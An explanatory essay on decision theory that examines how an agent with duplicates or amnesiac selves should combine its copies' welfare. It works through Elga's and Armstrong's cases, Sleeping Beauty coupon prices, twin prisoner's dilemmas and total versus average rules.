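# Combining the welfare of an agent's copies: equal and unequal weights in decision theory

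## Copies, linked choices and what has to be combined

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when the results are uncertain. Most of its textbook problems have one agent who makes one choice at one place and time. A smaller literature in philosophy and artificial intelligence research deals with agents who have copies. These copies are instances of the same agent who reason alike and therefore choose alike, and each may gain or lose from the choice they all make. To tell which option is best, such an agent needs a way to combine these gains and losses into one quantity. She might add them, average them, count only her own, or let one copy count for more than another.

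### The lever case

Suppose a machine duplicates an agent overnight. One copy, A, wakes in the original body, and the other, B, wakes in an identical new one. Their rooms look the same, each has a lever, and neither copy can tell whether she is A or B. Because they reason in the same way from the same evidence, either both will pull or neither will. If both pull, A gains 6 units of welfare and B loses 4. Otherwise nothing happens. Both know all of this. Should they pull?

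The sum 6 − 4 = 2 answers the question only if welfare should be added and a unit of A's welfare matters as much as a unit of B's. An agent who cared far more about B than about A would leave the lever alone, even if she agreed with everyone else about the rooms, the levers and the results.

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga describes a case close to this one, but without the lever or any other decision. Researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps and put the duplicate in a copy of Al's environment. The two wake in states that feel exactly the same. Elga argues that Al should then give equal credence (degree of belief) to being Al and to being the duplicate.

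In the case that gives Elga's paper its title, Dr. Evil is about to bomb the Earth from the moon and must decide whether to surrender. He has learned that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil cares nothing for duplicates, so on Elga's reasoning the threat gives him a reason to surrender only because he cannot rule out that he is the duplicate. Elga separates what Dr. Evil ought to believe from what he ought to do given his beliefs and values, because a villain who put his plans above his own safety could share all of Dr. Evil's beliefs and still launch the bomb.

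### Payoffs and the utility function

A copy's payoff is what that copy gains or loses in welfare, before anyone combines it with anything else. A's payoff from the lever is 6, whatever anybody thinks of it. The utility function belongs to the agent who decides. It is her ranking of outcomes, expressed in numbers, and it is what she tries to maximise. If u1, ..., un are the payoffs of n copies in some outcome, then

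U = F(u1, ..., un),

where F is the combination rule. In the lever case n = 2. Pulling yields F(6, −4), leaving the lever alone yields F(0, 0), and the agent does better by her own lights to pull if the first number is the larger.

People rarely notice F when there is only one copy, because a self-interested agent can set U equal to her one payoff. F becomes noticeable when an agent is duplicated or loses her memory. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) considers a woman who wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. He points out that it is not obvious that the Monday copy would give up one chocolate so that the Tuesday copy could have three. The payoffs are clear, but they do not settle whether the Monday copy gets more of what she wants by making the trade.

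The formula assumes that the agent's goals depend on her copies' welfare and that a unit of welfare means the same for each copy. Armstrong also describes an agent for whom the first assumption fails. She is devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips or raising shareholder value, and her own life and pleasure are secondary. Her copies have payoffs, but her utility function does not depend on them. An earlier post, *Anthropic decision theory I* (Armstrong 2011), gives such "selfless" agents the motto "Save the rainforests", while the selfish agent's is "Give me that chocolate bar". The second assumption is notoriously hard to justify between strangers. It seems easier to justify for two copies who were one person the night before, with the same tastes and the same nerves, but it could become harder again as their lives diverge.

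It is easy to confuse combining payoffs with weighing probabilities, since both may take the form of a weighted sum. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act a as

EU(a) = Σj P(a ↪ oj; x) · U(oj).

Here o1, o2 and so on are the possible outcomes, x is what the agent has observed, and P(a ↪ oj; x) is the probability that outcome oj comes about in the hypothetical case where she does a. The probabilities weigh outcomes of which only one will happen. A's gain and B's loss both happen in the same outcome, so the combination rule works inside U(oj), before any probability comes in. If a copy thinks she is equally likely to be A or B, her calculation of half of 6 plus half of −4 can look like an average over the two copies. But the halves are her chances of being A or B, which are separate from how much each copy's welfare matters to her.

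### Where copies come from

In the lever case, duplication creates two copies that exist at the same time. Amnesia can put one person in a similar position at two different times. Elga describes O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car and wakes briefly at 1:00 and at 2:00. By 2:00 he has forgotten the earlier awakening, so the two feel the same to him. At each awakening he is in much the same position as A and B, because he cannot tell which of two instances he is and can expect the other to think as he does.

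Philosophers of personal identity discuss fission, in which one person splits into two or more successors, each continuous with the original. In the lever case, A keeps the original body, which someone might offer as a reason to favour A. That reason does not apply when the successors divide the original equally.

A copy may also exist only as somebody's model of the agent. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 and a closed box. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. To predict so well, she needs an accurate representation of how the agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this representation as a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, though they allow that it might be a mental model, some notes on scratch paper or a computer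 simulation. Notes on paper have no welfare, so an agent's choice can be linked to something that contributes no payoff. The n in the formula should therefore count only those copies whose lives can go better or worse. Whether a very detailed simulation is such a copy is a hard question.

Intuitions about these cases are probably unreliable. Armstrong observes that duplication, merging and amnesia were not standard situations in human evolution, so our intuitions did not evolve to handle them. A quick verdict for or against the lever therefore deserves some suspicion.

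### Wants that contain the word "me"

A and B are mentally identical when they wake, but they do not necessarily want the same thing. Armstrong shows why with the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Their preferences match when each uses the word "my", but differ when each names his country instead, and the two men could want opposite sides to win the same war.

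Such words can't be replaced with a name either. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, he argues that the belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped and looked in his own cart. He must also believe "I am John Perry", which again contains "I".

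The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) pairs this with another of Perry's examples, in which two hikers both believe that a bear is attacking one of them. The victim curls into a ball and his companion runs for help, although they agree about who is who and what is happening. It also recounts David Lewis's story of two gods. Each knows every proposition true of their world, including which god lives on the tallest mountain and which on the coldest, but not which god he is. A and B are in the gods' position once they have read a full description of the experiment. Each knows that the lever helps A and hurts B, but not whether it would help *her*.

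Perry and Lewis wrote about belief, but the same word causes the same trouble in preferences. Suppose the agent went to sleep wanting only that things go well for her, and both copies wake up with that wish. If they pull, A's utility is 6 and B's is −4, so they rank the two outcomes in opposite orders, although no test of their minds could tell them apart. Armstrong describes selfish copies as each having the motto "everything to me!" and says each would draw the gain towards herself.

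If the agent had gone to sleep wanting the largest total for the two copies, or wanting A to do well above all else, both copies would have woken with the same ranking. So a combination rule that refers to the copies by name or role yields a single U that both copies share, while a rule containing "me" yields a separate U for each copy. In the lever case, the copies act alike under either kind of rule because neither knows which copy she is, but only a rule that refers to them by name or role guarantees that they have the same ranking.

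### Decision theories for agents whose choices are linked

An agent who has a rule for combining her copies' welfare still needs a view about which outcomes to associate with each of her options. The main decision theories disagree about this, as a game between two psychological twins in separate rooms shows. Each twin can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that twin gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

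Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. Nothing she does can change what her twin does, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin chooses. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. Cooperating would be excellent news, because her twin would almost certainly have cooperated too. In the standard objection to EDT, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking itself does no harm in this case, but an EDT agent gives it up because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. Some versions of EDT avoid this result.

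Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. She therefore cooperates with her twin, who runs the same procedure, and smokes, because the lesion does not run it. To apply the theory, she must work out what would follow if a mathematical function had an output it does not have, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to do this. Some philosophers also reject FDT's verdicts. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes in Newcomb-like problems, even though the people who take one mostly leave richer.

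Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT). In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) treats the agent as a program that receives her memories and sense data as input. She picks the output that leads to the best results across all the places where that program runs on that input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later version, in which she picks a policy, a plan that assigns an act to every possible input. She works out the best policy before she looks at any input, then does what it prescribes for the input she gets.

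Anthropic decision theory (ADT) is Armstrong's own proposal, which he describes as the version of UDT and FDT for problems about one's existence and place in the world. An ADT agent uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and does not ask how likely she is to be any particular copy. She assumes that her choice is linked to the other copies' choices, then maximises her utility function, which must specify her attitude towards those copies.

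### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Much of the argument about copies has developed around the Sleeping Beauty problem. The usual source is Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), though Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the common version, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, without telling her the day, and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin fell heads, they do not wake her again. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday. She knows the plan in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin fell heads? Some philosophers answer one half, and others, including Elga, answer one third.

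The incubator puzzle is like Sleeping Beauty, except that no one exists before the coin toss. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (Bostrom 2002) describes the original version, in which a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin and creates one man in one room on tails, or two men in two rooms on heads. The rooms are dark. The first man has a black beard and the second, if there is one, has a white beard, so each man can tell which one he is when the lights come on. Armstrong drops the beards and swaps heads and tails, so that tails means two copies in both puzzles.

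Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision by having someone offer Beauty a coupon each time she wakes. The coupon pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and how much she should pay for it depends on how she values her other copies. This bet differs from the lever case in two ways. The number of copies depends on the coin, whereas the lever case always has two. The coupon also pays Monday's copy and Tuesday's copy the same amount, whereas the lever helps one copy at the other's expense.

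The incubator raises a further difficulty because the men in it had no earlier self who could have decided how they were to weigh one another's interests. Beauty can make that decision for her later selves on Sunday, and the agent in the lever case can make it before she goes to sleep.

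## How one choice by linked copies yields several payoffs

To assess an option, an agent with copies can first work out which copies' choices are linked to hers, and then what each copy would receive if she and those linked copies all took the option. She then applies her combination rule to these payoffs to get a single number. If she is unsure how the copies would act, she does this for every outcome she thinks possible and weights each number by the probability of its outcome.

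In the lever case, if the agent pulls, the other copy does too. A then gets 6 and B gets −4, for a total of 2 if the agent adds the payoffs. People who disagree about whether she should pull may disagree about whether the copies' acts are linked, who gains and who loses, or how much B matters.

Armstrong proposes the principle that agents should decide the same way in two situations if the setup, the possible linked decisions and each agent's utilities under those decisions are the same in both, and all the agents know this, even if the situations differ in other ways. He grants that a causal decision theorist could object, because talk of linked decisions seems to assume evidential reasoning. He replies that even agents who follow causal decision theory would want others, including their own future copies, to follow the principle.

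### Which acts move together

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT, EDT and FDT agents all maximise expected utility but differ in how they work out what would happen if they took a given act. For each act, the agent builds what Yudkowsky and Soares call a hypothetical, a picture of the world if she did it, and judges how good that world would be. An EDT agent supposes that she has learned of her act and revises her other beliefs to fit. A CDT agent changes the act and whatever it causes, and leaves everything else as it was. An FDT agent changes the output of her decision procedure and everything that depends on it.

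None of this requires her to change her ranking of outcomes. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, takes the agent's utility function as given and then compares the three theories. An agent who switches from CDT to FDT could therefore keep her old combination rule, though writers disagree about whether FDT also commits her to some concern for her copies.

Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain the kind of dependence that matters to an FDT agent. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, and they agree because they compute the same sum. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. An FDT agent therefore treats a copy's act as varying with hers only if the same reasoning produces both. An EDT agent counts any correlation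 that remains after she takes into account everything else she knows.

Copies may also reason similarly but not identically. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), two agents in a prisoner's dilemma make decisions that are 80% correlated. When one of them supposes that her procedure outputs "cooperate", she gives the other a 0.8 chance of cooperating too. It is less clear where an FDT agent should get such a number. A full statement of FDT would need a measure of similarity between algorithms, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves to future work.

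An EDT agent can estimate the number from experience, but it may change as she learns more about herself. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) shows this for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor sorts people into categories and predicts one-boxing with a set probability for each. If the agent does not know her category, her choice is evidence about it, and so about what the closed box contains. If she knows both her category and its probability, the box is equally likely to be full whatever she takes. Similarly, her choice could stop being evidence about what an imperfect twin will do if she already knew what made them alike and how often people like that cooperate.

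### Linkings that confirm themselves

Armstrong defines a *linking* between two agents' decisions as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach. When twins can each cooperate or defect, there are four joint decisions. The linking "we will choose alike" rules out the two in which they differ, and "we will choose oppositely" rules out the other two.

He calls a linking *self-confirming* if, when two agents both believe it, their decisions make it true. Suppose twins who care only about their own payoffs both believe they will choose alike. Each compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, so both cooperate, and their belief is true. Now suppose both believe they will choose oppositely. Each expects nothing if she cooperates, because the other would defect, and $1,001,000 if she defects, because the other would cooperate. Both therefore defect, which makes their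 belief false.

Agents' decisions can also be linked for some choices but not others. Armstrong imagines two agents who may buy a coupon. Each has a 50% chance of liking its colour, which would make the coupon worth 5 pence more to that agent. They can safely assume that they will decide alike when the price is low enough that both would buy or high enough that neither would. In a narrow band of prices in between, making this assumption could lead one agent to buy because it liked the colour while the other refused, which would make the assumption false.

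At least two linkings confirm themselves in the twins' game. One is "we will choose alike." Armstrong notes that a CDT agent can be seen as accepting another, on which the other agent will decide as if their choices were independent. Two CDT twins who believe this both defect, and each is right about the other. So an agent can't choose between the two linkings just by checking which would come true.

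Armstrong's ADT agent will adopt a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. Armstrong defends this as a way to secure certain gains and does not claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory. He also argues that if the agents had a common ancestor, she would want them all to be able to cooperate this way. Duplicates have such an ancestor, the person who went to sleep, but she would want this only if she cared how her copies fared.

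### Superrationality

The idea that people who reason alike should treat their choices as one is older than FDT or ADT. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) calls reasoners *superrational* if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. He argues that if reason alone can settle whether to cooperate, all such players must reach the same answer. They will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and since each does better if all cooperate, each should cooperate.

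Hofstadter knew that this sounds like magic and compared it to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Someone who first writes 49 and then corrects it revises her belief about other people's answers without changing those answers.

In 1983 Hofstadter tried the argument on twenty friends. He asked each to send him a C (cooperate) or a D (defect), which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. If two players both chose C, each would earn $3, and if both chose D, each would earn $1. If one chose D and the other C, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. His letter told them to maximize only their own winnings, without regard to the total. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while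 the six who cooperated received $15 each.

One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then treated their choices as settled, calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. He used his own inclination as evidence about the other players but did not assume that his final decision would correlate with theirs.

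Abram Demski's Alignment Forum entry on superrationality notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of it. The principle Demski draws from Hofstadter's examples is to reason as if one controlled the other player's policy, and it applies only to symmetric games. Hofstadter's friends were a poor test of the principle because, unlike exact duplicates in identical rooms, they had no strong reason to expect one another to think alike.

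### The twin prisoner's dilemma in numbers

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) describes the game with two prisoners who can each take $1,000 from a transparent box or leave it there. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Leaving the money counts as cooperating, and taking it counts as defecting. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same figures in their game between twins, where dollars stand for units of utility. Here, dollars stand for units of welfare.

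| Agent | Twin | Agent's payoff | Twin's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| defects | cooperates | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| defects | defects | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Let w be the weight the agent puts on her twin's payoff when her own has a weight of 1. Her combination rule is then

U = (her payoff) + w × (her twin's payoff).

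Economists use a similar number to model altruism between strangers. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), the larger a player's altruism parameter, the more of her own payoff she will give up to raise her opponent's. The parameter cannot fall below zero, so the model rules out spite.

Let q be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. If the agent cooperates, her twin cooperates with probability q and defects with probability 1 − q. By EDT's reckoning, the expected utility of cooperating is

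q(1,000,000 + 1,000,000w) + (1 − q)(1,001,000w) = 1,000,000q + w(1,001,000 − 1,000q).

If she defects, her twin defects with probability q and cooperates with probability 1 − q, so the expected utility of defecting is

q(1,000 + 1,000w) + (1 − q)(1,001,000) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q + 1,000qw.

Subtract the second from the first, and cooperation wins when

2,000,000q − 1,001,000 + w(1,001,000 − 2,000q) > 0.

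For a selfish agent, w = 0 and the last term disappears. She cooperates when 2,000,000q is more than 1,001,000, which means q must exceed 0.5005. Her twin need only be slightly more likely than not to match her choice. If q is 0.8, she expects $800,000 from cooperating and $201,000 from defecting. An FDT agent who uses the same 0.8 in her hypotheticals gets the same two figures.

Lewis gives the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger. The threshold is low here because $1,000 is so small compared with $1,000,000. If the smaller prize were worth half as much as the larger, a selfish EDT agent would need q to exceed 0.75.

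Lewis himself sides with CDT and would defect even if he were certain that the prisoners would decide alike. To see what a CDT agent with some concern for her twin should do, hold the twin's choice fixed. If the twin cooperates, the agent's own cooperation lowers her payoff from 1,001,000 to 1,000,000 and raises her twin's from 0 to 1,000,000. If the twin defects, it lowers her payoff from 1,000 to 0 and raises her twin's from 1,000 to 1,001,000. Either way she gives up 1,000 and her twin gains 1,000,000, so cooperation wins when

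1,000,000w − 1,000 > 0,

that is, when w exceeds 0.001. The earlier formula gives the same result at q = 0.5, the value at which her choice tells her nothing about her twin's. The CDT agent need not believe that q is 0.5, since like Lewis she may be sure that the two will match. She just does not count the match in favour of cooperating. But she will still cooperate if a dollar for her twin is worth more to her than a tenth of a cent for herself.

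### Two reasons for the same act

The selfish EDT agent and the caring CDT agent both leave the $1,000. The EDT agent leaves it because her twin will probably do the same, which earns her $1,000,000, and she may not care what her twin receives. The CDT agent leaves it because doing so gives her twin $1,000,000, and she would do it even if the other prisoner were nothing like her.

A change of variable shows how closely these two reasons match. Let L = 2q − 1. This is the difference between the chance that the twin cooperates if the agent does, which is q, and the chance that the twin cooperates if the agent defects, which is 1 − q. Cooperation then wins when

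1,000,000(L + w) > 1,000(1 + Lw).

The condition is symmetric in L and w, so in this game a given amount of link promotes cooperation exactly as much as the same amount of concern. An agent with q = 0.5003 and w = 0.0006 has too weak a link to cooperate from self-interest alone and too little concern to cooperate from kindness alone. Together, the link and the concern make the left side 1,200 and the right side barely above 1,000, so she cooperates.

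Biologists make a similar switch when they explain why animals help their relatives. They can count an animal's effects on its relatives, weighting each effect by how closely related the two animals are, or they can count the effects of its social partners on the animal. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, researchers usually regard the two methods as equivalent because both predict the same overall response to natural selection.

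An observer who sees only that an agent cooperated therefore cannot tell which reason she acted on. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in game theory by comparing two norms of play. Under one, each player's opponents do the best they can for her. Under the other, each player pursues her own payoff but supposes that if she changed her strategy, everyone else would change theirs in proportion. The paper cites a proof by Ünveren and colleagues that in symmetric games the efficient outcomes of the first norm are almost always outcomes of the second too. It concludes that behaviour in social dilemmas cannot distinguish the two norms.

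Hofstadter ran into the same problem with his six cooperators, complaining that some of them had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating than about $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

To tell these reasons apart, one has to change the situation. Suppose the twin has no choice to make, and the agent can pay $1,000 to give the twin $1,000,000. An agent who cooperated only because of the link will keep her money, while one who cares enough about her twin will pay. Or suppose the agent learns what her twin has already chosen. A selfish EDT agent will then defect, because her choice is no longer evidence about her twin's, but the caring CDT agent will cooperate whatever her twin chose.

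Shafir and Tversky (1992) found something like the first of these patterns in people. *When to take one box, when to take two* recounts their experiments, which showed that someone may cooperate while unsure of the other player's choice, even though the same person would defect on learning that choice, whichever it was. A selfish EDT agent would behave this way, but so might people who had not thought through each possibility in turn, so the result is only weak evidence that people see a link between the two choices.

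### What equal payoffs hide

When the twins are certain to match, q = 1 and the advantage of cooperating shrinks to

999,000(1 + w).

This is positive for every w above −1. An agent who adds the two payoffs compares 2,000,000 with 2,000. If she averages them or counts only her own, she compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and if she gives her twin ten times her own weight, she compares 11,000,000 with 11,000. She cooperates in every case. She would defect only if she gave her twin's payoff a negative weight at least as large in size as the weight on her own. The combination rule makes no difference because each option pays both twins the same amount, and any sensible rule ranks a larger amount for both above a smaller one.

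An agent's choice may not reveal how it weights its copies' welfare when they all have the same prospects, even if they end up with very different payoffs. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty players may each send a telegram, and a player wins a billion dollars only by being the sole sender. If superrational players all send or all stay silent, nobody wins. Their best plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up, giving each a slightly less than 2% chance of the prize. At most one will win, but beforehand they all have the same expected payoff. An agent who cared twenty times as much about one player would choose the same plan, because whatever improves that player's chances improves everyone else's equally.

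Armstrong points out in a note that identical agents who follow identical strategies can't gain in expectation at one another's expense, so the question of how to divide the benefits arises only for agents who differ. A guard and an inmate, for example, may agree that they should cooperate but disagree about who should get most of the benefit. Armstrong says this turns a simple decision into a negotiation, and that ADT is incomplete until someone adds a fair or at least agreed method of dividing the gains. He assumes such a method exists but doesn't specify it.

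In the lever case, the copies are identical in everything they can observe but receive unequal payoffs. If A's weight is 1 and B's is v, the value of both pulling is 6 − 4v. The agent should therefore pull if v is below 1.5, as when it weighs the copies equally, but not if v is above 1.5, as when it counts B double.

In this case it hardly matters which decision theory she follows. Nothing happens if only one copy pulls, so a looser link makes pulling less likely to have an effect but does not change whether that effect is good or bad. Even a CDT agent, who holds the other copy's choice fixed, should pull whenever 6 − 4v is positive and there is some chance that the other copy will pull. With perfectly matched twins, the decision theory mattered more than the weight. A selfish CDT agent defected, while a selfish FDT agent cooperated, as did FDT agents with any other weight above −1.

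## Total, average and selfish rules for copies that count equally

If the agent in the lever case decides that A and B matter equally, she can still either add their payoffs or average them. Pulling the lever gives a total of 2 and an average of 1, while not pulling gives 0 for both, so she should pull under either rule.

Adding the copies' welfare and averaging it lead to the same choice whenever every outcome has the same number of copies. With n copies, the total is n times the average, and multiplying a utility function by a positive constant never changes which option has the highest expected utility. The two rules can lead to different choices only if some outcomes have more copies than others, as in Sleeping Beauty and the incubator.

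### The price of a coupon

At each waking, Beauty can buy Armstrong's coupon for £x, which pays £1 on tails. She values each extra pound as much as the last. Since she can't tell one waking from another, she will buy every time or not at all.

Suppose that Beauty cares only about an impersonal cause, such as saving the rainforests, and will give it whatever she wins. If the coin fell heads, she buys one coupon and the cause loses x. If it fell tails, she buys two and the cause gains 1 − x from each. On Sunday, the expected gain from a plan to buy is therefore

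½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive when x is below 2/3, so she should want her later selves to pay up to about 67 pence.

A Beauty who adds up her copies' payoffs does the same sum, though the money now matters because her copies enjoy it. If she cared about everybody, she would also have to consider the coupon's seller. Armstrong avoids this by making the seller a mindless machine and assuming that the coupon's value is created or destroyed, so nobody else gains or loses. He adds that Beauty need not care about everybody. She may want a chocolate bar for herself and not for Cinderella, as long as she doesn't mind which of her copies eats it.

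If Beauty averages, the second coupon adds nothing. Each copy gains 1 − x on tails, so the average gain is also 1 − x, and the plan to buy is worth

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x.

A Beauty who averages over her wakings has an indifference price of 50 pence. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, describes a Beauty whom averaging would suit, though it may seem a strange attitude for one woman who wakes twice. She takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it at once, and wakes for good a week later remembering only one of her tails wakings. If she values only the memory of pleasure, a second helping that she forgets is worth nothing to her.

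Both calculations use the ordinary probability of one half for tails, so the two prices differ only because the combination rules do. They nevertheless look like the odds of a thirder, who believes on waking that tails is twice as likely as heads, and a halfer, who believes that they are equally likely. The price Beauty will pay is therefore weak evidence of her credence. A thirder who considers only the coupon in front of her will pay up to 67 pence, and so will a halfer who adds payoffs and treats her choice as deciding both purchases if the coin lands tails. Armstrong notes that halfers who follow EDT generally make the same decisions as thirders who follow CDT.

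A thirder who also counted both purchases would go wrong. She would calculate

⅓(−x) + ⅔ · 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3,

and pay up to 80 pence. The second waking has then entered her sum twice, once by making tails more probable and once by doubling the gain. At 75 pence she would buy, although on Sunday she could have worked out that this plan loses 12.5 pence on average.

Philosophers have tried to settle Beauty's credence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Armstrong discusses attempts by Briggs and Hitchcock to show in this way that she should be a thirder, and objects that they implicitly assume something about how much the copies value one another. The Monday and Tuesday bets add up to a sure loss only for someone who cares about the sum, and a Beauty who cares about the average does not. The question of credence remains open. *Inference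 by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) sets out a common mathematical framework for comparing the main answers.

### From Sunday's plan to Monday's act

The calculations so far show only what Beauty would want on Sunday. To work out what she does when she wakes, Armstrong relies on a principle he calls *anthropic diachronic consistency*. An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future copy does not remember the commitment or has different preferences. Monday's copy, for example, cannot commit Tuesday's, because the drug would wipe out the memory. An agent could commit herself by putting money in escrow, making a public promise or resolving to be a consistent person. If her preferences change predictably, she risks losing money to anyone who trades with her before and after the change.

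This principle is enough for the Beauty with a cause, the one who adds up her copies' welfare and the one who averages it, since their later copies want exactly what Sunday's Beauty wanted. *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, an earlier post in Armstrong's 2011 series, uses a slightly different principle. If two versions of an agent have the same knowledge and preferences, the earlier one will never give up anything of value to change the later one's decision.

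A commenter objected that Beauty does not have the same knowledge when she wakes as she had on Sunday. Suppose history contains a trillion person-days if the coin falls heads and one more if it falls tails. A randomly chosen day is then almost twice as likely to be one of Beauty's days in the experiment if the coin fell tails, so on this view she learns something by waking. In reply, Armstrong restated the principle so that the earlier self will not pay to change the later self's policy. This answers the objection but brings the principle close to UDT. An agent who thinks new evidence can be a reason to abandon the policy will not accept the restated principle.

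The men in the incubator could not plan beforehand, as Beauty could on Sunday. Armstrong therefore adds a principle of *irrelevant outside details*, under which identical agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should make the same decision however their situations arose. He supports it by imagining another drug, which makes Beauty forget everything before Monday but leaves her preferences and knowledge intact. Someone then offers to sell her back her old memories for just long enough to decide about the coupon. She has no reason to pay, because the memories contain nothing relevant to the bet. The men can therefore decide as if they had come from a common ancestor, and the prices of 2/3 and 1/2 apply to them too.

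*Anthropic Decision Theory III* reaches the same result by having identical agents with shared preferences decide as if one agent controlled all their actions at once. It concedes that some people may reject the principle that adding or removing an extra copy changes nothing. An averaging agent has some reason to worry about this, since the price she should pay can depend on who else exists.

### Who belongs in the average

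Suppose Beauty averages over everyone, and Ω other people exist however the coin lands. The population is 1 + Ω on heads and 2 + Ω on tails. If she buys, the average falls by x/(1 + Ω) on heads and rises by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) on tails. At her indifference price these are equal, so

x = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

The price is 50 pence if there is no one else, about 57 pence with one other person, 65 with ten and 66.4 with a hundred. It approaches 66⅔ pence as the number of others, Ω, grows. The others' happiness doesn't affect the price, because the coupon changes only the copies' welfare. A Beauty who cares about the average welfare of the whole human race therefore bets almost exactly like one who cares about total welfare. The ancestor from whom the copies came could also affect the price, if Beauty counts that earlier self as a separate person.

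The price can also change because of a copy who never gets to bet. Suppose the incubator makes two men on heads as well as on tails, but on heads one of them can neither gain nor lose from the coupon. Buying now lowers the average on heads by only x/2, and the plan is worth

½(−x/2) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − 3x/4.

The averaging agent's price has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although the bettors' gains and losses are the same as before. Both outcomes now have two copies, so her price must match that of an agent who adds up the copies' welfare.

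Armstrong compares this with a known difficulty for halfers. Their usual theory, the self-sampling assumption, has each observer reason as if she were a random member of some "reference class" of observers. The larger the class, the closer halfers' answers in small cases come to thirders' answers, and the choice of where the class ends can seem arbitrary. An averaging agent must instead decide whom she cares about, which is at least a familiar kind of question.

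Philosophers raise a related objection to averaging in population ethics. A new child may lower the average welfare of everyone who ever lives if the ancient Egyptians were very happy, and raise it if they were miserable, so whether a couple should have a baby could depend on how well the Egyptians lived. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces such objections to non-separability, which means that the better of two additions to a population can depend on people whom neither addition affects. The paper argues that slightly modified versions of the objection still apply to a view that averages each person's lifetime welfare only with that of her contemporaries. Similarly, an agent who averages only over her copies can ignore the Egyptians but must still consider a duplicate in a distant city whom she can neither help nor harm.

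The average rule can also produce what looks like a fear of extinction. Armstrong describes two coupons that each pay £1, one if a certain event saves humanity and the other if an unrelated, equally probable event occurs. An agent who adds everyone's welfare values the coupons equally. An agent who averages prefers the unrelated coupon, even if she and the first agent agree on the probability of extinction, because the survival coupon pays only when the population is large and a pound adds little to the average. If each event has a probability of one half and survival means ten times as many people, the unrelated coupon is worth five and a half times as much to her.

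### Two kinds of selfishness

Even a selfish agent, who counts only her own payoff, may need a combination rule. She must care about some future version of herself, or she would have no reason to plan anything, and duplication and amnesia make it unclear who that is. Armstrong finds selfishness considerably subtler to define than altruism for this reason.

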